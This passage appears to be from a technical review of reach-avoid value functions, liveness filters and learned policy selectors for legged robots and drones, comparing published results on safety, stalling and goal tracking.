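This equation can't tell a stalled robot from one that is about to arrive. Suppose a robot is stuck 2 metres from its goal and 1 metre from the nearest wall, and every action leaves it where it is. Then $g=1$, $l=-2$, and the next state is the same state, so the equation becomes

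$$V=\min\{1,\ \max\{-2,\ V\}\}.$$

The right value is −2, since the robot never arrives. But every number from −2 to 1 satisfies the equation. For example, 0.5 does because $\max\{-2,\,0.5\}=0.5$ and $\min\{1,\,0.5\}=0.5$. A program that starts with an estimate of 0.5 will keep it forever, and the positive sign will wrongly indicate that the robot can reach its goal.

A deadline removes the problem, because the value with no time left is −2 and each step backward in time gives −2 again. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) points out that this works only if the calculation starts from the right value. A learning program needs a method that corrects any starting guess.

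Hsu and colleagues get this with a discount $\gamma$, which they interpret as the probability that the trial continues after each step. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends at once, and the robot scores the lower of its two current margins:

$$V(s)=\gamma\,\min\Bigl\{g(s),\ \max\bigl\{l(s),\ \max_u V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}+(1-\gamma)\min\{l(s),g(s)\}.$$

For the stuck robot, any value between −2 and 1 now has to satisfy $V=\gamma V-2(1-\gamma)$, and only −2 does. No value outside that range is a solution. With a discount of 0.99 and a starting estimate of 1, the gap between the estimate and −2 shrinks by 1% per update, and the estimate turns negative after 41 updates.

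The discount also lowers the value of states from which the robot does reach the goal. Suppose $l$ is 1 at the goal and −2 everywhere else, and $g$ is 1 throughout. A robot $n$ steps from the goal then has value $3\gamma^n-2$. With a discount of 0.99, this is positive up to 40 steps away and negative beyond that, although the robot could reach the goal from any distance. Hsu and colleagues prove that the error is always in this direction, so the discounted value may be negative when the goal is reachable but is never positive when it is unreachable. Under mild conditions the error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning then slows down. With a discount of 0.9999, the stuck robot's estimate would need 4,055 updates to turn negative.

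Li and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying both margins by a factor that shrinks with time. The factor is always positive, so it never changes a margin's sign, and the states with positive value are exactly the reach-avoid set for any discount. In the example, a robot $n$ steps away has value $\gamma^n$. A robot that never arrives has value 0, because its score of $-2\gamma^\tau$ rises towards zero as it waits, so the test must be $V>0$ rather than $V\ge 0$.

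That distinction is hard for a network to learn on a long route. At 500 steps and a discount of 0.99, the successful robot has a value of 0.007 and the stalled one has a value of 0, so an estimation error of 0.01 is enough to confuse them. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the value of long but successful routes also shrinks in problems with random outcomes, and divides the value by a factor that compensates for this. Other methods don't need the discount. *Contract2Reach* (2026) works backwards in time and relies on how it divides the equation into steps to correct wrong guesses. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a fixed horizon, which makes the discount unnecessary, although discounting can still help by rewarding earlier arrival.

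### How far to trust a learned value

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with training on an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties. Both were tested on a simulated particle that always moves upwards and can only steer sideways. With the right collision penalty, policies trained on the sum worked fairly well, though their routes often came close to the obstacles. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, these policies failed to steer round them when starting from the central region, while the reach-avoid policy was wrong only near the edge of its reach-avoid set. The sum used a discount factor of 0.95 in the first test, while the reach-avoid value used 0.9999, so part of the reach-avoid method's advantage may come from looking further ahead.

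The proof that the discounted value never overstates what is achievable applies only to the exact solution, and a network makes errors in both directions. Hsu and colleagues measured a *false-success rate*, which covers states where the network predicts a safe arrival but the learned policy fails. It was 6.6% for a simulated car with a tight turning circle, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car chases another. These rates combine crashes with runs that never arrive.

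If an accurate simulator is available, the robot can check the prediction before acting by simulating the reach-avoid policy from the state its next action would lead to. If the simulated policy reaches the goal safely, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the reach-avoid policy takes over. This works like model predictive shielding, except that the backup policy heads for the goal instead of a state of rest. For the car, this check reduces the false-success rate to zero by construction. Agile But Safe, a controller for a fast four-legged robot, uses a learned reach-avoid value to decide when a recovery policy should act.

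Even a perfect check establishes only that the robot could still reach the goal after the next action, not that it will. A task policy that drives in circles in the middle of an open room passes the check every time, so the backup never takes over.

### Liveness filters

A deadline closes this gap because waiting then uses up time the robot needs to reach the goal. Borquez and colleagues (2023) build a *liveness filter* on a value that depends on the time left.

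Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second has 10 seconds to reach a door 6 metres away. Let $V$ be the distance it could still cover before the deadline, minus its distance from the door. At the start $V$ is 4 metres, and it falls by 1 metre for every second the robot stands still. The filter lets the task policy do anything while $V$ is positive. If the robot stands still for the first 4 seconds, $V$ reaches zero, and the filter makes the robot drive to the door at full speed.

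The study compares three versions of this filter:

- The *least restrictive* filter switches to the controller that maximises $V$ as soon as $V$ reaches zero.
- The *smooth least restrictive* filter also waits until then, but picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that keep $V$ from falling.
- The *smooth blending* filter limits how fast $V$ may fall, with the condition $\dot V\ge-\beta V$ for some positive $\beta$. This is the barrier condition from safety filters, applied to the remaining slack.

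If $\beta$ is 0.5 per second, the blending filter lets the robot at the door stand still for the first 2 seconds. By then $V$ has dropped to 2. From then on, the condition requires a speed of at least $1-0.5V$, so the robot has to speed up gradually instead of sprinting at the last moment.

Borquez and colleagues prove that a robot under any of these filters reaches its target in time if it could do so at the start. In their simulated rocket landing, a planner that weighs fuel against distance missed the pad without a filter. With a filter, the rocket got very close but in most cases ended slightly outside. The proof assumes continuous control, but the simulated controller acted once every 0.0005 seconds, which was enough to delay the switch. With the least restrictive filter, the rocket reached the pad once a small margin was added so that the filter stepped in before $V$ reached zero. The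 study reports distances, energy use and computing time for individual runs, but no rates of timeouts or collisions.

The liveness filter doesn't account for obstacles, so it still requires full speed if a crowd is standing between the robot and the door after 4 seconds. Borquez and colleagues also build safety filters, but these have their own value function, and two separate filters can require incompatible actions. Guaranteeing both safety and liveness requires a single value function that includes both margins and the deadline.

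### A four-legged robot on an obstacle course

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) calculate such a value for a robot that must also choose between gaits. The robot, a Unitree Go1, crosses a course based on dog agility contests, with poles to weave through, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. It has separate gaits for the slope, the overhang and the slippery ground, and a normal walk for elsewhere.

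The planner keeps one value function for each gait. At every backward step, it compares the value of continuing in the current gait with the value of switching to another, and keeps the better one. The planner chooses to crawl under the overhang, where any other gait leads to a collision, and uses other gaits elsewhere because crawling is slower.

The model of the robot has only four continuous variables (two for position, one for heading and one for forward speed) to keep the calculation feasible. It allows for a disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second, which has to cover pushes, slips and every difference between the simple model and the real robot. The grid has 980,000 points, and one calculation with a 90-second horizon took about seven hours on a laptop processor. A fifth variable with 40 grid values would increase that to nearly 12 days. Once the values are stored, the robot looks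 up its next command in about a millisecond, and a lower-level controller turns the command into leg movements.

In simulation, the researchers compared this planner with three that look ahead for at most 2.5 seconds. Each planner ran 100 trials at each level of disturbance. Trials continued after a collision and ended when the robot entered the goal or after 40 seconds. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot reached the goal and, of those, the percentage without a collision.

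| Planner | Reached, 0.2 m/s | No collision | Reached, 0.4 m/s | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | 100 | 99 | 99 | 81 |
| Predictive control | 100 | 84 | 100 | 48 |
| Predictive control with barrier condition | 100 | 90 | 100 | 44 |
| Sampling-based | 93 | 17 | 89 | 15 |

At the strongest disturbance, about 80 of the reach-avoid planner's 100 trials met the full requirement, compared with 48, 44 and 13 for the other three. It was also about two seconds faster than the two predictive controllers, so its greater safety did not come from waiting. The study counts timeouts separately from collisions, and hardly any trials stalled. The one trial in which the reach-avoid planner missed the goal was a timeout. The barrier condition caused no stalls, probably because the controller could violate it at a penalty when no allowed action was left, which also helps explain the collisions.

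The planner collided in 19% of its successful trials, even though its guarantee should rule out collisions. Borquez and colleagues explain that a disturbance of 0.4 metres per second, added to the errors of the simple model, can exceed the 0.5 metres per second allowed for in the calculation. The collisions were shallow, with an average depth of 4.8 centimetres on a grid with 10-centimetre spacing. But the two predictive controllers' closest approach also averaged only 1 centimetre inside an obstacle, so a few centimetres account for some of the difference between 81% and 48%.

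The real robot completed all 20 runs without a collision, ten with each of two lower controllers, while people pushed and dragged it. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. In one run, somebody dragged the robot into the edge of an obstacle zone and it walked out. The group's earlier planner could not have guided it out, because its model treated a robot in an unsafe region as frozen.

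### When the assumed disturbance is too large

After those collisions, an engineer might want to raise the bound above 0.5. The guarantee would then cover more situations, but fewer starting states would have a guarantee.

Suppose a drone with a top speed of 2 metres per second has to reach a landing area within 10 seconds. If the assumed wind can push it back at up to 0.5 metres per second, it can gain at least 1.5 metres every second, so it is guaranteed to arrive from up to 15 metres away. If the assumed wind is 1.5 metres per second, that distance shrinks to 5 metres. At 2 or more, no starting point outside the landing area has a guarantee, even if the real wind is a light breeze. In that case, a planner that follows the value uphill still flies towards the landing area with no guarantee of arriving, but a shield that allows only certified actions hands control to its backup.

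The drone can avoid some of this pessimism by measuring the wind. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested this with a small drone in a narrowing laboratory canyon. Air pushed back from the walls, so the disturbance grew as the walls got closer together.

Before each action, the program calculates all the positions the drone could reach over the next few steps. The action passes if none of these positions touches a wall and the drone could return to its current state from all of them. Assuming a larger disturbance expands the set of reachable positions and shrinks the region from which the drone can return, so fewer actions pass. If an action fails, a conventional controller replaces it and the learning policy skips that training step.

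One version fixed the disturbance bounds at the worst case. The other used a simple regression model to predict the average disturbance over the next few steps and its standard deviation $\sigma$ from recent states, actions and disturbances. It then set the bounds at the predicted average plus or minus $3\sigma$. Over five flights with each version, 25% of actions in the canyon passed with the fixed bounds and 63% with the updated ones. With fixed bounds, the program rejected long runs of actions in the narrowest part, where flying was hardest, so the policy gathered little experience there.

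These figures count actions that passed a test. Hadjiloizou and colleagues report neither timeouts nor collisions, so we can't tell from the study whether the looser bounds made the flights less safe. Something outside $3\sigma$ would break the guarantee, and they say the method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. The rejections also don't show that the drone would have stalled. The replacement controller was also flying to the next point on the route, and in the flight plotted for the fixed bounds, the drone came out at the far end. Excess caution here mostly led to lost training data.

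### Choosing a route that suits the wind

Sometimes the wind is too strong for any controller to hold the drone on its route, however well it has measured the wind, and the drone has to fly somewhere else. *BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) starts from a calculation of when the wind is too strong.

A barrier condition is *feasible* in a state if the motors can produce at least one action that satisfies it. Suppose a drone can fly at up to 2 metres per second in any direction and the wind adds its own velocity $d$. With $h$ the distance to an obstacle and the condition $\dot h\ge-2h$, the drone's best option is to fly straight away from the obstacle, which leaves a margin of

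$$2+\nabla h\cdot d+2h.$$

Here $\nabla h$ points directly away from the obstacle. If a wind of 2.75 blows straight at the obstacle, the margin is $2h-0.75$, which is negative within 37.5 centimetres. On the sheltered side, the same wind pushes away from the obstacle, and the margin is never negative. A route that passes 30 centimetres from the obstacle is therefore acceptable only on the sheltered side.

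Choi and colleagues prove that the condition is feasible in every safe state as long as the wind strength doesn't exceed a threshold $d^*$. Above $d^*$, no action satisfies the condition for at least one combination of wind direction and safe state. In the example, $d^*$ is 2, the drone's top speed. The threshold depends on the machine, the obstacles and the barrier condition, and a better controller can't raise it. When the condition is infeasible, the guarantee is lost, though the drone may still avoid a crash by slipping past sideways.

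BRACE therefore changes the route. An upper policy chooses a velocity twice a second, and a conventional controller, running 40 times a second, carries it out. The upper policy receives a *belief* about the wind, which the program derives from the difference between the drone's actual position and the one its model predicted. Two filters process these differences, one tuned for slow changes and one for sudden ones. The belief consists of five numbers: the estimated push in two directions, the uncertainty about each, and the probability that the wind is currently changing fast.

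The policy's action is the sum of two networks' outputs. A *nominal* network uses information about the drone, the goal and the nearest obstacle, and a smaller *residual* network adds a correction based on the belief. The two are trained together. To split the credit for a good result between them, the program divides the action's likelihood under the nominal network alone by its likelihood under both. If the ratio is 0.3, the nominal network gets 30% of the credit and the residual network gets 70%. Another network estimates the worst future safety violation, and an action that lets this estimate worsen too quickly gets a penalty instead of credit.

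The most realistic test used a simulated city with a wind field based on measurements. BRACE reached the goal safely in 92.8% of trials, compared with 72.6% for a version without the belief, averaged over five training runs each. Every BRACE run did better than every run without the belief.

The other tests used two invented maps where the wind changes abruptly between zones. The wind's force ranged from 10% to 50% of the drone's weight, or from 20% to 40% in a narrower version. The table shows success rates for the best of five training runs, over 2,500 trials. In the middle column, a single network receives the belief along with all the other inputs.

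| Map and wind | No belief | Belief, one network | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four zones, full range | 45.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Four zones, narrower range | 61.8% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Two zones, full range | 51.2% | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Two zones, narrower range | 87.0% | 88.2% | 100.0% |

In three of the four rows, most of the improvement comes from the belief and little from splitting the policy in two. The 100% success rate in the last row is also uncertain, because its lower confidence limit ranged from 78.5% to 99.8% across the five BRACE training runs.

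Knowing the wind helped much less when the route was fixed. A predictive controller given the same wind belief but required to follow a path midway between the obstacles did worse on both maps than the learned policy without any belief. A planner that used the belief to keep revising its velocity came closer to BRACE but still trailed it by 14 to 22 percentage points. The policy's nominal and residual networks also depend on each other. With the residual network switched off, success over the full wind range fell to 15.9% with four zones and to zero with two, so the nominal network can't serve as a fallback.

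Choi and colleagues then flew a real 27-gram drone between virtual obstacles, with four blowers producing two wind zones. When the zones pushed in opposite directions, 16 of 20 flights succeeded with the belief and 11 of 20 without it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference ($p=0.176$). When both zones pushed the same way, 13 of 20 flights succeeded with the belief and 5 of 20 without it, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance ($p=0.025$). The learned policy needed no retraining for the real drone. But because the obstacles were virtual, the drone never flew through the disturbed air around a real one.

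A BRACE trial ends at the goal, in a collision or when time runs out. The paper reports only the success rate, so we can't tell whether the belief prevented crashes, stalls or both. On the four-zone map, 40.6% of trials failed over the full wind range. An engineer would want to train the drone to be less cautious if most of these failures were timeouts, where it hovered safely in places it couldn't leave, but more cautious if most were collisions.

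BRACE also comes with no guarantee before the flight, because the safety condition only shapes the training and nothing enforces it afterwards. Choi and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the success probability from the simulated trials. For the 59.4% result, the limit is 57.8% at 95% confidence. It counts arrival as well as safety, so a policy that never moved would get a limit of zero. The limit holds only for winds drawn at random from the same distribution as in the simulation, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee covers every wind up to its bound.

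## Can a learned selector balance goal tracking against recovery?

BRACE's upper policy chooses a velocity. A *selector* is a simpler upper layer that only chooses which of several trained policies acts. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early selector for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which reached 3.1 metres per second. At the time, most legged robots that had to avoid obstacles stayed below 1 metre per second.

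### A learned alarm for a running robot

He and colleagues first trained an *agile policy* to reach a goal within seven to nine seconds, using a reward that favours speed and penalises collisions and idling far from the goal. They then ran the policy through 200,000 simulated trials and used the results to train a network that estimates a reach-avoid value. This value works like the one in the previous section but with the signs reversed, so a negative value predicts a safe arrival. It assumes that the agile policy chooses every action. This makes it easier to learn, because training needs no search for the best action, but it predicts only how this policy will do. A slower policy might get through a gap that the value marks as dangerous.

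The recovery policy takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05 or more. It needs a velocity to follow, and the program uses the same network to find one. The robot's current velocity is one of the network's inputs, so the program can replace it with a candidate velocity $c$ and see whether the agile policy could safely continue from there. It then solves

$$\min_{c}\ d(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat V(c)<-0.05,$$

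where $\hat V$ is the network's estimate and $d(c)$ is the distance to the goal after the robot has followed $c$ for 0.05 seconds. The recovery policy in Recovery RL only reduces risk, but this one moves towards the goal whenever it safely can.

He and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The speeds cover only successful trials, and the last timeout figure is 100% minus arrivals and collisions.

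| Controller | Arrived | Collided | Timed out | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1 | 5.7 | 15.2 | 2.08 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 1.41 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian with recovery | 70.5 | 2.8 | 26.7 | 1.22 m/s |

Adding recovery to the agile policy reduced collisions by 16 percentage points but raised timeouts by 14.2 points, so in effect most of the avoided collisions became timeouts. Arrivals rose by 1.8 points, less than the variation between training runs. The added caution is still warranted, because without recovery the agile policy collides almost four times as often and arrives no more often.

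He et al. attribute the timeouts to dense obstacles that form dead ends. A search over the next 0.05 seconds can't find a way out that starts with a long detour away from the goal. They suggest giving the robot a memory or a hint about the overall route, much like the navigation layer that engineers add to safety filters.

The balance between collisions and timeouts also depended on the training signal for collisions. Because collisions happen suddenly, He and colleagues made this signal rise gradually over the ten time steps before each one. Without this gradual rise, 14.7% of trials ended in a collision and only 3.6% in a timeout. Changing the alarm threshold between −0.001 and −0.1 made much less difference.

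The real robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. One site was a playground with few obstacles, so the real tests may have had fewer dead ends than the simulated one.

### Three policies for a humanoid

He and colleagues set the alarm threshold by hand, but Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the selector itself in *HWC-Loco*, for the Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid robot. They wanted it to withstand pushes, sensor faults and unfamiliar ground without the loss of performance they expected from max-min training. Their objective therefore has the constrained form described in the section on worst-case planning. It computes reward under the nominal model and applies the worst case only to a measure of instability. Another constraint limits how far the robot's movements can differ from recorded human ones. Lin and colleagues found this problem hard to solve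 with one network, so they divided it among three.

The first is the task policy, which they call the goal-tracking policy. It learns under the ordinary training conditions to follow a commanded velocity $v^c$ and turning rate $\omega^c$, with the reward

$$r=a_1\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert v^c-v\rVert^2}{\sigma_1^2}\Bigr)+a_2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(\omega^c-\omega)^2}{\sigma_2^2}\Bigr).$$

The reward is highest when the robot's velocity $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ match the command. Another network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from about an hour of recorded human walking, jogging and running, and the policy loses reward when that network can easily tell them apart.

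The second is the recovery policy. Its training applies random forces of up to 200 newtons along each axis to every part of the body, adds strong sensor and motor noise, and changes the velocity command five times a second. It also starts trials in awkward postures.

Lin and colleagues write the recovery policy's objective, which includes the task reward, in max-min form, although they reject that form for the controller as a whole. In practice, training draws difficult conditions at random and doesn't search for the worst ones. They suggest adding learned adversaries in future work.

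The recovery policy's reward allows larger velocity errors than the task policy's and encourages a default standing pose. These choices suit a policy that acts briefly, but they could make it stall if it controlled the robot all the time.

The stability constraint uses the *zero-moment point*, the point on the ground where the ground's reaction force has no tendency to tip the robot over. If this point leaves the area supported by the feet, the robot soon loses its balance. Lin and colleagues calculate it as

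$$p_{\text{ZMP}}=p-\frac{z}{g}\,\ddot p,$$

where $p$ is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, $z$ is the height of that centre, $\ddot p$ is its horizontal acceleration, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The instability measure is the distance from this point to the centre of the support area. (The paper prints the constraint as a lower limit on the distance, but a larger distance means less stability, so it presumably means an upper limit.)

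Suppose the centre of mass is 1 metre high and directly above the middle of a foot 25 centimetres long. Accelerating forwards at 1 metre per second squared moves the zero-moment point back by 10 centimetres, close to the heel. At 1.3 metres per second squared, the point passes the heel and the robot starts to tip. If the robot stands still, $\ddot p$ is zero and the point stays in the middle of the foot. The stability constraint, like the barrier condition in the first section, is therefore easiest to satisfy by not moving, and only the reward encourages walking.

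### How the selector weighs a fall

The third network is the selector. A hundred times a second, it estimates the future return from using each of the two policies and picks the higher one. Lin and colleagues train it with *Double DQN*, a standard method for choosing among a few options. One network picks the best next option and a slightly older copy estimates its value, which reduces the tendency to overestimate. The selector maximises

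$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(r_t-c\,\mathbb I[\text{switch}]-\alpha\,\mathbb I[\text{fall}]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Each $\mathbb I$ is 1 when the event in brackets happens and 0 otherwise. "Fall" means any failure that ends the trial early. The switching penalty $c$ is 0.001 in the training settings, too small to matter much beside a tracking reward of about 1 per step. The designer sets the balance between safety and progress mainly through $\alpha$.

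An invented example illustrates the effect of $\alpha$. The task policy earns 1.1 per step and the recovery policy 0.8, and the robot has just stumbled. Half a second of recovery would certainly prevent a fall, but the discount of 0.99 makes the lost tracking reward worth 11.9. If the task policy keeps control, the robot may fall after half a second. The fall would then cost 66.6 in future reward, plus $0.605\alpha$. Recovery is worthwhile if the probability of a fall is above these values:

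| Weight on a fall ($\alpha$) | Hand over if the chance of a fall exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 200 | 6% |

Even with $\alpha=0$, the selector has an incentive to prevent falls, because a fallen robot receives no further reward. Lin and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this. With $\alpha$ at 0, 20 or 50, the selector used the task policy most of the time and the recovery policy only in rare dangerous moments.

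With $\alpha=200$, the selector became overly conservative. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because penalties for falls are large but rare. The example suggests that the larger $\alpha$ could also be the cause, since even a selector that had learned its objective perfectly would hand over more readily. Lin and colleagues report no success or tracking scores for this setting, so neither explanation can be ruled out. A better learning method might fix unstable training, but a selector that was already following its objective would need a smaller $\alpha$ to become less conservative.

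The discount makes a reward 500 decisions away count for almost nothing, as in the long tasks described earlier, but here 500 decisions take only five seconds. If the robot repeatedly stumbles at a step and recovers, the selector has little incentive to accept a second of low reward for better progress later.

### What recovery costs in tracking

Lin and colleagues trained each controller three times and tested it in 1,000 simulated environments for 12 seconds. "Low speed" means forward commands of up to 1 metre per second, and "high speed" means 1 to 2. The table compares the task policy alone with the full controller.

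| Test | Success, task policy | Success, HWC-Loco | Tracking, task policy | Tracking, HWC-Loco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, low speed | 99.90% | 100.00% | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Stairs, low speed | 96.60% | 99.98% | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Slopes, high speed | 98.51% | 100.00% | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Stairs, high speed | 72.60% | 84.34% | 1.11 | 1.07 |

On stairs at high speed, recovery raised the success rate by 11.7 percentage points and reduced the tracking score by about 4%. A version with a smaller $\alpha$ fell in between, with a success rate of 78.92% and a tracking score of 1.10, so the designer can adjust the balance by changing $\alpha$.

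The trade-off looks worse on slopes at low speed, where the tracking score fell by 7% and success rose by only 0.1 points. Whether this caution is excessive depends on how much harm a fall does. If every failure was a fall, the task policy fell about once every 1,000 trials of 12 seconds, or once every three hours and 20 minutes of walking. At that rate, it would fall two or three times in an eight-hour shift, and a factory might well accept a 7% lower tracking score to avoid that.

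The gains were larger when something disturbed the robot. Under impulses that abruptly changed its speed by 1 to 2 metres per second, success rose from 58.13% to 81.27%. Under constant forces it rose from 61.20% to 75.95%, and with up to 10 kilograms of extra load it rose from 61.44% to 69.86%. Lin and colleagues report no tracking scores for these tests, so it isn't clear how much progress the robot gave up.

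The paper's text overstates one result. It attributes a drop from nearly 85% to around 60% on stairs at high speed to making the selector less sensitive and removing the recovery policy, but the paper's table gives 78.92% and 72.60% for those two changes. The figure near 60% belongs to DreamWaQ, an earlier method that also lacks the training on human movement.

On the real H1, the selector switched back and forth between the policies while people pushed, pulled and kicked the robot for a minute. The robot also climbed 15-centimetre steps and 20-degree slopes at 0.3 metres per second. These demonstrations are encouraging, but the paper gives no success rate for them.

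### Would a robot standing still count as a success?

Lin and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of "successful traverse" in different scenarios. "Traverse" suggests that the robot has to cross something, but they don't state a minimum distance or speed. If success only means staying upright for 12 seconds, a robot that never moved could score 100%.

Widespread stalling is unlikely, because a stationary robot should score poorly on tracking when the command is at least 1 metre per second, and HWC-Loco's average tracking score is close to the task policy's. But a few stalls would barely lower the average. On the fast stairs, if a stalled robot scored half as much as the task policy, stalls in 7% of trials would explain the whole drop from 1.11 to 1.07. More than half of the additional successes could then be robots that had stopped.

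Distance would be a better check, because a robot that stayed upright without moving would have a distance near zero. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) reports the humanoid's average distance across all trials, along with its success rate and crossing time.

The HWC-Loco paper also leaves its main motivation untested. Lin and colleagues argue that a single max-min policy would track commands poorly, but they don't compare HWC-Loco with such a policy, or with the recovery policy alone, in the main text or the appendix. They do report in the appendix that the robot "often remains stationary" early in training. However, they attribute this to difficult terrain and addressed it by starting on easier ground. The results are good evidence that adding recovery to this task policy prevents failures, but they can't show that separating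 tracking from recovery avoids a stall that max-min training would have caused.

### Charging the selector for lost time

A selector for robot arms avoids some of this ambiguity by making delay costly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, left an existing task policy unchanged and trained a selector to choose among four options:

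- *Execute* lets the task policy continue.
- *Retry* moves the arm back to the best of its last 15 states.
- *Repair* moves it back to the best of its last 30 states in which it wasn't touching anything.
- *Reset* abandons the attempt and starts again.

The selector receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and -1 for failing. It also loses 0.02 for each time step, 0.1 for each retry, 0.3 for each repair and 0.5 for each reset. Ten retries therefore reduce the reward as much as a failure does, before counting the time they take. Running out of time counts as failure, so the arm can't succeed by staying where it is.

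The selector can also detect a stall directly. One of its inputs is the ratio of how far the gripper has moved to the size of the commands it received. A low ratio suggests that the arm is pushing against something.

Zhang and colleagues tested the selector with four task policies in simulation and replaced five consecutive actions in each trial with random ones. On the longest tasks, the selector raised the success rate by an average of 39.2 percentage points. For the strongest task policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, success rose from 40.2% to 87.2%. Successful attempts took only 5 to 15% longer. Trials that used a reset counted as failures, so the improvement doesn't come from extra attempts.

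This success is partly due to the task. A gripper that misses a cup can usually go back to where it was half a second ago, but a falling humanoid can't.

### Predicting what each policy can achieve

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, take a different approach to selecting policies for a humanoid. For each policy, they train one network to estimate $F$, the probability that the robot will avoid a fall or other failure for the next second. Another estimates $C$, the probability that it will do what the planner asked, within a set tolerance, if it doesn't fail. The selector compares the products

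$$J=F\times C.$$

In an invented example, the planner commands a brisk walk. A precise policy has $F=0.95$ and $C=0.6$, so $J$ is 0.57. A robust policy has $F=0.99$ and $C=0.5$, so $J$ is about 0.50. A policy that just stands is the safest, with $F=0.999$, but its $C$ might be 0.01, which would make it a poor choice with a $J$ of about 0.01.

However, safety has priority. If $F$ for the current policy stays below 0.9 for 60 milliseconds, the selector switches to the best policy whose $F$ is at least 0.9. If no policy reaches 0.9, it picks the one with the highest $F$ and ignores $C$. In less urgent cases, it sums another policy's advantage in $\log J$ over successive steps and switches to that policy when the total passes 40. At 50 decisions a second, a policy that is 2.7 times as likely to succeed as the current one takes over after about 0.8 seconds. In one simulated push, the selector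 switched to a robust standing policy within 40 milliseconds and switched back 0.48 seconds later.

The program also makes small changes to the requested speed and body height to increase $J$ before it compares policies. It starts again from the planner's original command ten times a second, so these changes can't add up and bring the robot to a stop.

The table gives results for a simulated Unitree G1 that must walk while holding its hands in set positions. Tracking error is averaged over 16 quantities and given in units of the permitted tolerance. Survival is averaged over ordinary commands, extreme commands and a sudden push of 3 metres per second.

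| Controller | Tracking error | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | 0.549 | 93.6% |
| Robust policy | 0.568 | 97.7% |
| Learned gate | 0.565 | 97.7% |
| Energy-based selector | 0.542 | 96.8% |
| Policy trained only to stand | 0.656 | 77.0% |

The robust policy is close to the comparison missing from the HWC-Loco paper. It trained with the same reward as the general policy, but with stronger pushes and weights on the robot's wrists. Used alone, it had the same survival rate as the best selector and only about 3% more tracking error than the general policy. So a policy can be robust without stalling. However, the robust policy's training averaged over random disturbances, as HWC-Loco's recovery training did, so the result doesn't show what a true max-min policy would do.

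The tracking error is also a crude measure of progress, because only three of the 16 quantities describe the robot's movement across the floor. On a walking test, a policy trained only to stand has an average error of 0.656, which is within tolerance.

The learned gate is a selector trained by reinforcement learning, as in HWC-Loco, with a penalty of 100 for a fall. In 56% of episodes it never left the robust policy. This resembles HWC-Loco's behaviour at $\alpha=200$ and suggests that a large fall penalty can make a learned selector settle on its most cautious option. Staying with the robust policy did little harm here because that policy could also walk well.

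The energy-based selector had about 4% less tracking error than the gate, but its survival rate was 0.9 points lower. Much of its accuracy came from adjusting commands. Without this step, its tracking error was 0.554, between the errors of the general and robust policies.

Most of the selector's safety came from $F$. When Ye and colleagues made the selector ignore $F$, survival under pushes fell from 96.4% to 78.9% when walking and from 95.3% to 58.6% when standing. When they instead removed the rule that delays switching, switches per episode rose from about two to 31, but survival and tracking changed little. So frequent switching isn't always harmful, at least in simulation.

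### Adding recoveries without changing old successes

Retraining a selector to handle a new kind of push can change its decisions everywhere, including on walks that used to go well. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, designed a method to prevent this. They begin with a controller that already recovers from many disturbances, and each update works like this:

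1. The program finds a push that makes the current controller fail.
2. It searches for a short correction, added to the controller's normal commands, that lets the robot recover.
3. It trains an entry rule to start the correction in the states where it is needed. The rule must reject every state recorded during earlier successes.
4. It keeps the correction only if the robot now recovers without help and repeats every protected run exactly.

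If the entry rule never fires during a recorded run, the controller issues the same commands as before, so in a simulator without randomness the run is identical. This proof covers only the recorded runs, since the rule could still fire wrongly in a state they don't include.

Each correction lasts about 0.4 seconds and then fades out, so it can't keep control indefinitely as the backup did in front of the crate. A correction could still leave the robot upright but behind schedule, which is why Li and colleagues warn that counting robots that stay upright "overstates recovery". In two of their four tests, a simulated humanoid had to complete the whole movement and end close to its planned motion. In the other two, a simulated G1 only had to reach the end without falling.

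Two updates in each of the four tests raised total successful recoveries from 60 to 122 out of 192 new pushes. The updated controllers lost none of the original controllers' successes. When Li and colleagues retrained the entry rules without protecting old runs, the total rose from 122 to 144, with 33 recoveries gained and 11 lost. The robot also failed in eight of the previously protected runs.

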